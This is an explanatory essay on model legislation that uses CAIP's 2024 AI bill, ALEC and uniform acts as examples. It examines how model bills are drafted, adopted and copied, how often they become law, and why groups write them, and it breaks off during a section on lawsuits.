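# Model legislation and what it reveals about a movement's aims

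## What a model bill is

A model bill is a complete draft statute that people outside a legislature write for lawmakers to copy or adapt. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington, published one for Congress. Its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA) provided for permits, hardware monitoring and emergency powers over advanced AI, according to CAIP's *Release* (2024). The draft had no sponsor in Congress at the time, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. Critics took the text as evidence of what AI safety advocates would enact if they could. Whether that reading is fair depends partly on what kind of document a model bill is.

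Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The AI safety movement consists of the organisations, funders, researchers and activists who work to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. It has no common membership or governing body, so nobody could have approved CAIP's draft on its behalf.

### From outside draft to law

Anyone may write a federal bill, but only a member of Congress may introduce one. Members may do so "for any reason", according to *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* (2023), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. It is normal for the text of a bill to come from outside Congress. The service's *Sources of Legislative Proposals* (2008) lists advocacy groups as a source of bills alongside constituents, the executive branch, foreign governments and the press.

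A group with a finished draft first has to find a member of Congress to sponsor it. The member may introduce the draft as it stands or redraft it, according to the guide to lawmaking on THOMAS, the Library of Congress's former website for legislation. Some redrafting is likely either way, because nearly all House members use the Office of the Legislative Counsel, though House rules don't require it. The office's attorneys put bills into the House's language and form, and a bill may go through several drafts there.

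Introducing a bill requires little of the sponsor. In the House, the member signs the bill, attaches a statement of the constitutional authority for it and puts it in a wooden box on the chamber floor, the "hopper", or emails it to the clerk. Members may introduce any number of bills, and between 1973 and 2020 they averaged about 20 bills and resolutions each per two-year Congress. They typically sponsor bills they support (Oleszek, *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of House Bills*, 2023), but they sometimes introduce one as a courtesy to the president, a constituent or an interest group. The sponsor can then add the words "by request" to put some distance between themselves and the text. Cosponsors commit to even less. They do not sign the bill, and they can withdraw by saying so on the floor until the last committee has finished with it.

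An introduced bill is thus fairly weak evidence of what its sponsor is prepared to fight for. A model bill without a sponsor has not even been introduced, and only the group that wrote it has committed to it.

Once the House has numbered a bill and referred it to a committee, the bill belongs to the House, and the sponsor can make even minor corrections only by amendment or by introducing a new bill. The Speaker chooses the committee, almost always on the Parliamentarian's advice. Many bills go no further, but H.R. 9497, a 2024 bill to set up a federal centre for AI research and evaluation, won committee approval. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CAIP among the bill's endorsers and gives that approval, on 11 September, as the last action. Unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends, and a member has to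 reintroduce them in the next one.

To become law, a bill must pass both chambers in identical form and go to the president for signature. The House passed only 8.3 per cent of the measures its members introduced in 2021 and 2022, and that figure includes resolutions that could not become law.

State legislatures, where most model bills go, follow a similar process. In Utah, for example, a legislator submits an idea as a bill request, and a nonpartisan staff attorney reviews existing law and writes the bill, according to the Utah Legislature's *How Ideas Become Bills, Then Law*.

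### Documents that look like model bills

Several other kinds of document resemble a model bill, or share its name, and differ from it in who stands behind the text.

| Document | Who writes it | Who approves it | Is word-for-word enactment the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model bill | An advocacy group, trade body or association of officials | Whoever the group's own rules name, which may be only its staff | Usually not; lawmakers may take parts |
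| Uniform act | A drafting committee of the Uniform Law Commission | The commissioners, then a vote by states | Yes |
| Model code, such as the Model Penal Code | The American Law Institute | The institute's council and members | No; legislatures start from it |
| Discussion draft | A lawmaker's or committee's staff | The lawmaker who publishes it | No; the lawmaker expects to revise it |
| Message bill | A member's office or party leaders | The sponsor | Passage is not the main purpose |
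| Policy framework | Legislators, agencies or outside groups | Its authors | There is no statutory text to enact |

A discussion draft is bill text that a lawmaker publishes for comment before introducing it. It can look identical to a model bill, with the same numbered sections, definitions and penalties, but an elected official has attached their name to it, if only provisionally.

Members introduce a message bill mainly to state a position, with little expectation that it will pass. The Congressional Research Service, however, uses the phrase for the numbers H.R. 1 to H.R. 20, which recent Houses have reserved for the majority and minority leaders and which often go to each party's top priorities. Some of those bills are serious attempts to make law (the tax and spending law of 2025 was H.R. 1), so a low number doesn't show that a bill was introduced only to state a position. Members also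 choose other numbers for their associations. Since the 109th Congress (2005–2006), they have repeatedly introduced flat-tax bills as H.R. 1040, after the form on which Americans file their income tax.

A policy framework sets out goals or recommendations without statutory language. The Senate's bipartisan AI working group published one in May 2024. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) criticized it in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere*, which said that "the roadmap has no destination" and offered RAAIA, which would create a new government office, as the alternative. Two months later, CAIP issued its own framework. *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* (2024) acknowledged that major legislation would be hard to pass that year and proposed only cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protections.

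Readers can learn more from a model bill than from a framework, because the bill's drafters have to decide which developers need a permit, which official grants it and what happens to a company that goes ahead without one. A framework can call for "appropriate oversight" without settling any of these details. Critics therefore have far more to quote from a model bill, including details that its drafters may have cared little about.

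### Uniform acts and the Model Penal Code

The word "model" has a technical meaning in American law that predates its use by advocacy groups. It comes from the Uniform Law Commission, which first met in 1892 and has since drafted more than 300 acts for the states. All the commissioners are lawyers, appointed in most states by the governor. They work unpaid, and state appropriations cover most of the Commission's costs.

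The Uniform Law Commission's procedure is slow by design. By its own account, anyone may suggest a subject, and a study committee then decides whether to recommend an act. A drafting committee works with a hired expert, advisers from the American Bar Association and observers from interested organisations, and posts its drafts for comment. The commission considers each draft for at least two years, and all the commissioners go through it section by section at two or more annual meetings. The states then vote, with one vote each. Approval requires a majority of the states present and at least twenty states. An approved act then goes to the legislatures.

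The Uniform Law Commission calls some of its acts uniform and others model. According to the Commission's *What is a Uniform Act?*, an act is uniform if the Commission has good reason to expect that many states will pass it and if having the same provisions everywhere is a principal objective. *What is a Model Act?* defines a model act as one for which uniformity is at most a secondary aim, or one that can achieve its purposes even if some states adopt only parts of it.

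State drafters usually change a uniform act less than a model act. In *Using model or uniform acts for bill drafting*, Micheli advises California drafters to keep the wording of a uniform act as far as possible and to adjust only details such as numbering, punctuation and headings. A model act is more often a starting point. Neither kind binds anyone. APHSA (2024) notes that even if every state adopted a uniform act in the same form, one state could not enforce it against another as a contract.

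The Commission also generally avoids topics on which political differences make wide enactment unlikely, according to the Wisconsin Policy Project (2021), and it aims for "balanced, enactable legislation". A uniform act is therefore a decent guide to what its drafters thought legislatures would accept. An advocacy group has no such rule, so its draft may not reflect what it expects legislatures to pass.

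The Model Penal Code is the best-known model law from outside the Commission. The American Law Institute, a private association of judges, practising lawyers and law professors, approved it in 1962 as a systematic criminal code for states to work from. Duke Law Library's *Researching Uniform Laws and Model Acts* (2008) uses it as an example of a text whose language legislatures can take as a starting point for their own. The Code is respected because of its drafters' expertise. A state can borrow its definitions of criminal intent without adopting its approach to sentencing.

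The Center for AI Policy (CAIP)'s draft is closest to the model act in how CAIP meant lawmakers to use it. In *Model Legislation* (2024), CAIP said it hoped congressional offices would use "part or all" of RAAIA, and it offered to help adapt portions to different needs. Uniformity among states was not relevant because RAAIA was a federal bill.

### How ALEC adopts and retires a model

The most controversial producer of model bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which conservative activists and state legislators founded in Chicago in 1973. State legislators can join for $200 for two years, according to ALEC's *Legislative Membership*, which says nearly a third of them are members. Elsewhere ALEC puts the share at almost a quarter. In 2019 the Center for Public Integrity, working with USA TODAY and The Arizona Republic, reported that companies and other private members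 pay at least $12,000 to join and another $5,000 for a seat on one of the task forces that debate and draft the models.

ALEC's *Position Statements* (2013, updated October 2026) sets out the current rules. Only elected officials may introduce a proposal. One of eleven task forces hears from experts, discusses the proposal and votes on it. The board, made up entirely of elected officials, then decides whether to approve it.

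Kjose (2011), in *35 Day Mailing*, sent members of ALEC's civil justice task force the operating procedures as revised in May 2009. Sponsors had to submit a draft 45 days before a meeting, and staff circulated it at least 35 days before. Legislators and private members, such as companies, voted separately, and a motion needed a majority of each, so either group could block a proposal. Once a task force approved a model, it became ALEC policy without a board vote unless a director called for a formal review within thirty days. In a review, supporters and opponents shared twenty minutes to address the board, which could affirm the text, reject it or send it back.

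The 2009 rules let any regular member of a task force, including private members, introduce a model bill, but the current rules reserve that right for elected officials. The two separate votes appear to remain, since InfluenceWatch describes them in a more recent account. The board does not approve every draft. In January 2023, according to the campaign site SFOF Exposed, it returned one to the commerce task force after bankers' associations objected that the text would let government dictate business decisions.

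ALEC's models now also expire after ten years unless the members renew them. In 2019 an ALEC executive described a review at least every five years. ALEC says its library holds more than 1,000 models, and at its 2026 annual meeting it approved 74 (61 new, ten renewed and three amended). One model bill on AI, the Right to Compute Act, which ALEC adopted in 2025, is close to the opposite of what CAIP proposed. It would allow government restrictions on the lawful use of computing only where they are narrowly tailored and demonstrably necessary to a compelling interest.

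ALEC warns in its position statement that a model may not reflect the view of any individual member, but also describes adopted models as the perspective of the organisation and its members. Both can be true of a text that passed by majority vote. ALEC's *Model Policy*, a 2014 page, went further than this warning and called the models "academic documents for individual study". That description is hard to reconcile with the 2009 rulebook, which gave preference in task force appointments to legislators who sponsored ALEC's models in their own legislatures.

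Other groups across the political spectrum do similar work. On the right, the Tenth Amendment Center drafts bills to help states resist federal law, and the American Federation for Children promotes model school choice bills. On the left, the State Innovation Exchange began in 2012 as a counterweight to ALEC, and a liberal library of model bills was called ALICE. The nonpartisan Council of State Governments was a larger source of copied bills than ALEC in the years the 2019 investigation covered.

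Groups that issue model bills differ in their procedures as much as in their politics. At NCOIL, an association of legislators who work on insurance, a model needs a legislator to sponsor it, a committee vote and ratification by the executive committee, and it comes up for review every five years. For the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, *Model Laws* describes two votes, each requiring a two-thirds majority. CAIP issued RAAIA in its own name, and its announcement mentioned no vote by legislators, other AI safety groups or anyone else outside the organisation.

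## How often model bills become law

State legislatures enact hundreds of copies of model bills each year. It is harder to say whether copied bills become law more or less often than ordinary ones, because existing counts use different samples and measures.

### Enactment rates in the states

In 2013, Molly Jackman, a research fellow at the Brookings Institution, published an early independent count in *ALEC's influence over lawmaking in state legislatures*. She took the 169 ALEC models that the watchdog site ALEC Exposed had marked as most significant and searched a legal database for state bills from the 2011–2012 session with the same language. She found 132, in 34 states. Twelve of them, or 9 per cent, became law (her table lists only eleven), and the governor of New Hampshire vetoed another.

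Jackman's ALEC bills passed less often than the average state bill, by any of the three estimates cited here. She described their chance of passing as better than most legislation's, but she was comparing them with Congress, which passed under 2 per cent of the bills introduced in the same two years. State legislatures pass a much larger share. LexisNexis' *Why Some State Legislatures Pass More Bills* puts the average at about 20 per cent over a two-year cycle. The bill-tracking company FiscalNote gives 26 per cent for 2024 in its *2024 state sessions recap* (2024). *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) puts the average above 30 per cent, though that figure may include resolutions, which pass more easily.

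Jackman's sample probably explains part of the gap, because the models that a watchdog considers significant are likely to be the ones that provoke opposition. The most popular model in the sample, an immigration enforcement act, appeared in 23 states but became law only in Alabama. The sponsor's party also mattered. Jackman reported in *ALEC & State Legislation* that Republicans sponsored every bill that passed except one, which a committee introduced, and that none of the 11 bills with Democratic sponsors reached a floor vote.

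Counts that include more bills give higher rates. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) reports ALEC's claim that states enacted 115 of the 826 bills based on its proposals in 2009, or 14 per cent. The 2019 investigation by USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity covered models from every kind of group. The two newspapers compared nearly a million bills from the fifty states and Congress with known models. They found at least 10,000 bills that legislators had copied almost entirely from models over eight years. More than 2,100 of those became law, or about 21 per cent, which is close to the ordinary rate for a state bill.

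| Set of bills | Introduced | Enacted | Share enacted | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State bills matching 169 ALEC models, 2011–2012 | 132 | 12 | 9% | Brookings |
| State bills based on ALEC proposals, 2009 | 826 | 115 | 14% | ALEC, cited by Hertel-Fernandez |
| Near-copies of any known model, over eight years to 2019 | At least 10,000 | More than 2,100 | About 21% | USA TODAY and The Arizona Republic, with the Center for Public Integrity |
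| All state bills, per two-year cycle | Not given | Not given | About 20% | LexisNexis |
| All state bills, 2024 | Not given | Over 21,000 | 26% | FiscalNote |
| All bills in Congress, 2024 | About 4,800 | Not given | 1.1% | FiscalNote |

These rates cover only bills that legislators introduced, and they never introduce many of the models. In Jackman's Brookings data, the five most popular models account for about 60 of the 132 bills. That leaves about 72 bills for the other 164 models, so more than half of the 169 had no matching bill in those two years. Nine models account for all eleven laws in her table. Some of the others may have succeeded in earlier years or in different words, but in any one session legislators don't introduce most model bills.

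A model bill can fail many times and still become law in several states. ALEC's Asbestos Transparency Act, which makes people with asbestos-related cancer seek money from a compensation trust before they can sue a company, was introduced in at least 32 states from 2012 and became law in 12, according to the Center for Public Integrity. After Arizona created school vouchers for disabled pupils in 2011, legislators in 19 other states debated 93 nearly identical proposals. Most of these bills failed, but five of the states, about a quarter, enacted one.

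The odds also depend heavily on the state. Colorado enacted 74 per cent of its bills in 2024 and New Jersey 0.5 per cent. In New York, legislators introduced more than 18,800 bills in 2025 and enacted 2,301 of them, or 12 per cent, according to FiscalNote's *2025 state sessions recap*. Some of this variation arises because some states let a bill stay alive for two years and others for only one. Still, a bill introduced in Colorado is much more likely to become law than one introduced in New York, whoever wrote it.

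### How researchers measure copying

Political scientists usually detect text reuse with cosine similarity, a technique borrowed from plagiarism detection. The software counts how often each word occurs in each text, treats each list of counts as a vector with one dimension per word, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The score runs from 0, when the texts share no words, to 1, when they use the same words in the same proportions.

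Suppose two very short bills contain only these words:

| Word | Bill A | Bill B |
|---|---|---|
| developer | 2 | 2 |
| permit | 1 | 1 |
| fine | 1 | 0 |
| prison | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the counts word by word and adding the results gives (2 × 2) + (1 × 1) + (1 × 0) + (0 × 1) = 5. The length of each arrow is the square root of the sum of its squared counts, which is √(4 + 1 + 1 + 0) = √6 for Bill A and also √6 for Bill B. Dividing 5 by the product of the two lengths, √6 × √6 = 6, gives 5/6, or about 0.83.

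A score of 0.83 suggests copying, probably correctly in this case. Bill A fines developers while Bill B imprisons them, but this difference barely lowers the score. If the drafter of Bill B had instead used the words "company", "licence" and "penalty" throughout, the score would have been 0, even though the two bills would have done much the same thing.

Laws on the same subject share vocabulary even if nobody copied anything, so a middling similarity score is weak evidence of copying. In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018) compared nearly 400 enacted bills on 12 policies, after removing numbers, punctuation and common words such as "the". They scored each law's similarity to the closest match from a state that had acted earlier, and the average was 0.63. Indiana's 2000 law on abandoned infants scored 0.71 against the 1999 Texas law, from which it plainly took passages.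 Oklahoma's 2011 self-defence law scored 0.88 against Florida's 2005 law, even though a small change in wording had made a large legal difference by extending the right to use deadly force to people at work.

The newspapers used a stricter method, searching for identical text, so they found near-verbatim copies but missed bills in which legislators had reworded an idea. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a young legislator he would bring ideas home from ALEC meetings, "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'" Counts of copied bills also leave out cases where a model bill influences policy without becoming law. A Wisconsin bill on campus speech, copied almost word for word from the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank in Arizona, failed in the legislature, but the state's universities then adopted rules that incorporated its ideas.

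For both reasons, 10,000 is probably an undercount of the bills that drew on a model. Looser matching can overcount them, because bills often repeat procedural wording and passages of existing law, so a shared phrase may be boilerplate. The Center for Public Integrity ran a separate search for identical phrases and found tens of thousands of bills that shared them, but it traced the origin of the language in only dozens. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) describes software trained to separate provisions that contain the same policy idea from those that merely concern the same topic. None of the enactment counts above used such a method.

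### Who wrote the words first

A match between a law and a model bill does not establish which came first. In *Interest Group Influence in Policy Diffusion Networks*, Garrett and Jansa (2015) examined whether states take their wording from one another or from interest groups. They collected the enacted laws on self-defence and on insurance coverage for abortion, and scored each law's similarity to the others on its subject and to an interest group's model. The self-defence model came from ALEC and the abortion insurance model from Americans United for Life. When they linked each law to its closest match, the interest group was at the centre of the network on both subjects. *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* (Jansa and Garrett, 2015), a summary of the research for general readers, reports that Oklahoma's self-defence law scored 0.948 against ALEC's model.

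This is good evidence that ALEC's text was the version that spread, but weaker evidence that ALEC originated the policy, because Florida passed its self-defence law before ALEC adopted the model, which it later withdrew. Jackman found the same order elsewhere. She reports that Arizona passed its immigration act before ALEC took it up, and that ALEC's model on disclosing fracking chemicals began as a Texas law.

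Her table of enacted "ALEC bills" includes a 2011 Texas fracking law, which appears to be the law that ALEC copied. Without it, her stated total of twelve falls to eleven. One law hardly changes the rate, but the same mistake could occur many times in a database of 10,000 matches, and a program that compares only wording would not catch it. Someone has to check the dates and, where possible, ask who drafted each text. Even that may not settle where a bill came from, since companies also write state bills. The New York Times reported that ExxonMobil had written the fracking model.

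In such cases, ALEC took a text from one state and carried it to legislators in others. Jackman thought legislators would still borrow from other states if ALEC did not exist, though probably not the same bills at the same rate. That seems right, so a count of matches is a better measure of how far a text has spread than of how much power its publisher has.

### Why legislators copy

The leading explanation for copying is that many state legislators lack the time and staff, which political scientists call policy capacity, to write laws themselves. In a 2012 interview, Gene Whisnant, a state representative in Oregon, called ALEC "a great resource" for a part-time legislator. His staff consisted of his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week when the legislature was out of session. ALEC offered legislators like him finished bills, expert witnesses and a research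 service. In the early 1990s, ALEC said the service answered 100 to 200 requests a month.

Hertel-Fernandez tested the explanation with a 1995 ALEC scorecard that listed 231 state enactments of ALEC model bills. ALEC had a motive to exaggerate, but the scorecard was for internal use, and he matched nearly all the listed proposals in the ten states he checked to real legislation. He combined the scorecard with a survey of legislators from the same year. The median state had enacted three ALEC bills. His statistical model predicted about two enactments in a state where legislators spent the most time on policy, and 14 where they spent the least and focused instead on activities such as campaigning and casework. Conservative states and states that spent less on their legislatures also enacted more ALEC bills.

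He found a similar pattern among 1,236 individual legislators in ten states. Those with no committee leadership posts, and therefore less access to committee staff, were predicted to draw about 17 per cent of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7 per cent for those with three or more posts. Capacity made the most difference among legislators who already agreed with ALEC. As the number of leadership posts fell, the predicted share rose from 10 to 35 per cent among the most conservative legislators but barely changed among the most liberal.

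Some of these legislators might have sponsored ALEC bills only to please business, without expecting the bills to pass. Hertel-Fernandez therefore repeated the analysis using only bills that became law. Legislators without leadership posts still relied on ALEC more than leaders did, so symbolic sponsorship alone cannot explain the pattern.

Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that his evidence covers a single year, includes no comparable group on the left, and is correlational. Mary Kroeger, whose work Jansa and Garrett describe, reached a different result, finding that legislators with more experience and resources were more likely to introduce ALEC models. The findings may be compatible, because Hertel-Fernandez measured ALEC's share of each legislator's bills, and a senior legislator who introduces many bills could use more ALEC models even if they made up a smaller share of the total. Still,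 the claim that inexperienced legislators are the ones who copy model bills is less secure than the claim about poorly resourced legislatures.

Hansen and colleagues support the second claim with different data. They studied 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014, half of which had a model bill. They ranked legislatures by professionalism, an index of staff resources, session length and salaries, and found that less professional legislatures copied more. On a 100-point scale, a law's predicted similarity to earlier laws was about 21 points lower in California, the most professional legislature, than in New Hampshire, the least, and about nine points higher when a model bill existed. Staff funding seemed to be the main reason less professional legislatures copied more, but that result lost statistical significance when the researchers relaxed their model's assumptions, and they call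 it suggestive. Their data can't be used to estimate how often model bills succeed, because they chose only policies that had already spread.

Legislators can be careless when they copy model bills. Missouri's governor vetoed a bill in 2014 because it cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from an ALEC model. Reporters for the 2019 investigation interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half said they knew they had sponsored a model, while 20 either did not know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the bill. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania Republican, had put his name to 72 copied bills from groups on both the left and right, and 13 of them became law. Members of the Pennsylvania House recruit cosponsors with short memos that leave out the bill's text and don't have to identify its author.

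A legislator who copies a bill without reading it closely may enact provisions that nobody in the legislature would have chosen. Groups that write model bills therefore have some reason to be careful with the details, which may become law unchanged in a poorly staffed legislature.

### Copying in AI bills

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI legislation and have found few wholesale copies of model bills. *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union, examined 1,804 state and federal bills from January 2023 to mid-April 2025. It compared them with three model bills: one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one that the human resources company Workday reportedly developed, and one from ALEC.

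The software compared sentences instead of whole-document word counts. For each pair of sentences of at least ten words, it calculated how many insertions and deletions would turn one into the other. A bill counted as highly similar to a model if it contained matches of 80 per cent or better for at least ten of the model's sentences. Twelve bills met that test for the Lawyers' Committee model, nine for Workday's and four for ALEC's. Together they make up at most 1.4 per cent of the sample. The 10,000 copies the newspapers found were about 1 per cent of the bills they searched, so the rate for AI bills does not look unusual, though the two methods are too different for a close comparison.

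The threshold for a match affects the result. Journalists at The Record had linked six state bills to the Workday model in 2024. Pham and colleagues confirmed most of them and added one from Oklahoma, but a Connecticut bill on the journalists' list fell below the threshold. The researchers also trimmed long bills to the passages around AI keywords, which could hide some matches.

Here too, it is unclear whether the model or the bills came first. The Lawyers' Committee released its model in December 2023, but four of the twelve matching bills date from 2023. Unless legislators introduced all four in the last weeks of that year or amended them later, the shared wording probably came from the bills or from an older text.

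*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a paper for an April 2026 conference, covers more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025. It reports that copying between states is rare and mostly confined to definitions, while repetition within a state is common. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for instance, defines a "deployer" as an entity that uses an AI system, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) lists many other state bills with the same definition. Bills that share this definition can still impose different duties on deployers.

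Bills on frontier AI have mostly followed the same pattern. In 2026 legislators in six states, including Illinois, Michigan and Utah, introduced bills on catastrophic risks from AI models, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*. A Massachusetts bill reproduces California's adopted text, and most of the others add provisions of their own. Their common source was a law already in force, so legislators were working from text that another state's legislature had passed and its governor had signed. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) shows that agencies copy too, with West Virginia and Utah using passages from a template by TeachAI, an outside group, in their school guidance.

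Pham and colleagues counted how many matching bills were introduced but did not report how many became law. Among AI bills in general, passage rates vary by subject. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, tracked 386 state bills up to October 2025. Of the 114 on responsible governance, 44 (39 per cent) had passed. The researchers suggest that these were mostly proposals to set up institutions, which meet little ideological resistance. Of the bills on transparency and trust, 15.5 per cent passed, and bills to protect individuals passed at an even lower rate. A model bill that creates a task force is therefore probably much more likely to pass than one that restricts what companies may build.

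### Congress, and whether model bills are only aspirational

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the states, and any bill is much harder to pass in Congress. Eidelman and colleagues found that on average 41 per cent of state bills reach a vote or other action on the floor. In the fifteen sessions of Congress they studied, only about 23,000 of 172,000 bills did, or 13 per cent, and far fewer became law. None of the counts above includes a separate rate for model bills in Congress. If legislators copy bills because they lack staff, copying should also be less common in Congress, where members have larger staffs and professional drafters. An ALEC official similarly said that members of Congress deal with lobbyists through their staffs, while state legislators deal with industry more directly.

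Outside drafts do reach Congress. In September 2024 a senator introduced the AI Civil Rights Act, which follows the Lawyers' Committee model almost sentence by sentence but omits its title on data security. The bill expired with that Congress. The clearest success is the Right to Try Act, which lets terminally ill patients seek drugs that the Food and Drug Administration has not fully approved. The Goldwater Institute promoted it in the states first, and 41 of them passed it. Goldwater's chief executive told reporters that the plan had been to win as many states as possible to put pressure on Congress. President Trump signed a federal version in May 2018. CAIP had no comparable series of state laws to build on when it published RAAIA.

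Most model bills fail, as do most bills, but in the states a near-copy of a model becomes law about as often as other bills do. Model bills as a genre are therefore not only aspirational. Groups such as ALEC write for legislatures that may enact their text unchanged.

"Aspirational" fits federal model bills better, if the word means only that they are unlikely to pass. RAAIA's chances in 2024 were very small, but so were those of almost every bill before Congress that year, including many that their sponsors badly wanted to become law. CAIP's defenders therefore cannot use those odds to show that it did not mean what it wrote, nor can its critics infer from ALEC's record in the states that CAIP expected its text to be enacted.

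## Why groups write model bills

Some groups write a model bill because they want a legislature to enact it. Others want something to bargain with, a plan for the next crisis, grounds for a lawsuit or a way to show donors where they stand. The purpose affects what the bill contains and how far it departs from the law the group would choose if it could enact anything.

### A template for enactment

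The most obvious reason to write a model bill is to give busy legislators a text they can enact, as ALEC has done with many of its health models. ALEC's *Amicus Brief to the 11th Circuit Court of Appeals* (2011) lists 35 states that had enacted its model for high-risk insurance pools, 16 that had enacted its tax deduction for organ donors and nine that had enacted its programme for donated cancer drugs. The counts are ALEC's own, and they don't show how many of those states would have acted without a model.

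A group that wants its bill enacted has reason to leave out anything that would lose votes. The resulting template, like a uniform act, is therefore likely to be milder than the group's ideal policy. It will also tend to follow the conventions of existing statutes and leave blanks for local details such as agency names.

### An opening bid

An opening bid is a demand set above what a group expects to get, to leave room for concessions. A group's minimum demand is the weakest law it would consider adequate. If legislators are likely to weaken any bill they receive, a group that starts with its minimum demand may end up with less.

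California's 2018 privacy law shows how a group can use a draft bill to bargain, even if it would gladly see the whole draft enacted. A campaign led by Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, gathered enough signatures to put a privacy statute on the ballot, then withdrew it when the legislature passed a weaker one. The campaign's text would have let consumers sue companies over any violation, while the legislature's allowed such suits only over data breaches. Mactaggart may well have wanted everything in the original, since he returned in 2020 with a second initiative that strengthened the law.

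Authors who expect to bargain have reason to add provisions they are willing to give up, such as higher penalties or wider coverage than they think necessary. In the bill's text, these look the same as the provisions they consider essential.

Experiments suggest that ambitious opening demands often work between two parties who want a deal. Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler found in 2001 that the side that made the first offer in simulated negotiations usually got the better price. The advantage disappeared when the other side focused on its own target or on its opponent's alternatives. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo, and about 17 per cent agreed. When the researchers first asked for two years of weekly volunteering and then only for the zoo trip, half agreed to the trip. The gain disappeared when a different person made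 the smaller request, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that one group's extreme draft helps another group's moderate one.

Model bills differ from these experiments in that a legislator can ignore an advocacy group's draft, and opponents can quote its harshest provisions against every later proposal. A high demand probably helps more when the group has some leverage. Mactaggart had leverage because voters could have passed his measure without the legislature. A group with no sponsor and no comparable threat has much less reason to expect concessions.

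### The Overton window

A strong draft might also change what people regard as reasonable, even if nobody negotiates over it. Advocates often call this moving the Overton window. Joseph Overton, of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the mid-1990s. According to Lehman (2009), the center's president, Overton arranged the possible policies on an issue from less free to more free and observed that only a group of neighbouring policies was politically acceptable at any one time. Politicians can safely support policies inside this window but risk losing elections by supporting those outside it.

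The Mackinac Center's *A Brief Explanation of The Overton Window* attributes most movement of the window to slow changes in social values, and describes politicians as followers more than leaders. The idea that an extreme proposal moves the window by itself is not part of the original theory. According to Wikipedia's *Overton window*, Lehman has also said that the concept is an explanation of how ideas come in and out of fashion, not a recommendation to make extreme proposals.

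The role of think tanks in the theory is to make the case for policies that politicians avoid. Support may follow, in Lehman's words, "sometimes years later". The Mackinac Center cites its own work on education as an example. This is weak evidence, because the center has an interest in the claim and many other things were changing opinion about schools at the same time.

There is little direct evidence that publishing a strong proposal shifts the Overton window. The closest experimental evidence comes from a 2022 study by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, which used the animal rights and climate movements to test whether a radical faction makes people more supportive of a movement's moderates. It did, but the effect came from radical tactics such as property destruction, not from a radical agenda. A group that publishes a strong bill has at most a radical agenda, so the study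 gives little reason to expect the same effect from model bills.

### A proof that the idea can be drafted

A group that settles the details of its idea in a full bill can show that an agency could administer it. This may help the group politically, since Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* lists technical feasibility among the qualities that make a proposal more likely to succeed, along with reasonable cost and public appeal.

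This purpose usually accompanies another, so examples of it alone are hard to find. The Alaska Health Freedom Act comes close. Its supporters needed wording that opposed the federal requirement to buy health insurance without claiming that a state could cancel a federal law, a claim that courts would almost certainly reject. According to a document in the Alaska State Legislature's file on the bill, the text declared a separate policy for Alaska, which left the attorney general free to argue that the federal law was unconstitutional.

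A draft meant to show that an idea can work will be most detailed where sceptics doubt it. The bill's main mechanism is therefore better evidence of the movement's aims than any particular threshold or penalty.

### A plan kept ready for a crisis

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three separate streams of problems, policies and politics. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, reviews his theory. When the streams meet, a policy window opens, and a proposal that had no chance the year before may pass. The window can close quickly, and by the time policymakers notice a problem it is often too late to design a solution. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon's observation that successful advocates therefore "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

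The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act followed this pattern closely. Aryanpur's *Law Professor Drafts Legislation with CDC* reports that Lawrence Gostin, a law professor at Georgetown University, had been working on it with an advisory committee for several years before the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax outbreaks that followed. He had a draft ready by 23 October. The ACLU's *Q&A On the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* reported that governors and legislators in states including New York and California were soon calling for its adoption, although it was not yet clear whether the second draft, from December, was final. Legislators later introduced bills based on it in 36 states, and by one count 20 states had enacted a version or were about to.

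A crisis plan is likely to contain stronger powers than an ordinary template because its drafters expect legislators to accept more after a disaster. Gostin's act covered officials' powers to monitor health threats and manage property, and both left and right criticised it. The ACLU called it a throwback to a time before the law recognised basic protections for fairness. Supporters of such a bill can reasonably reply that they want officials to have these powers only in an emergency. But the statute stays in force afterwards, so critics can fairly ask who would declare the emergency and what would end it.

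### A vehicle for a lawsuit

A group can also write a state law to bring about a federal court case. Yingling and Mallinson (2024), in *Courts-First Federalism*, argue that ALEC and allied states use model bills for this purpose. A state enacts a law that tests the limits of federal authority, someone sues, and a federal court has to rule. If the case reaches the Supreme Court, the ruling can set a precedent that binds every state.

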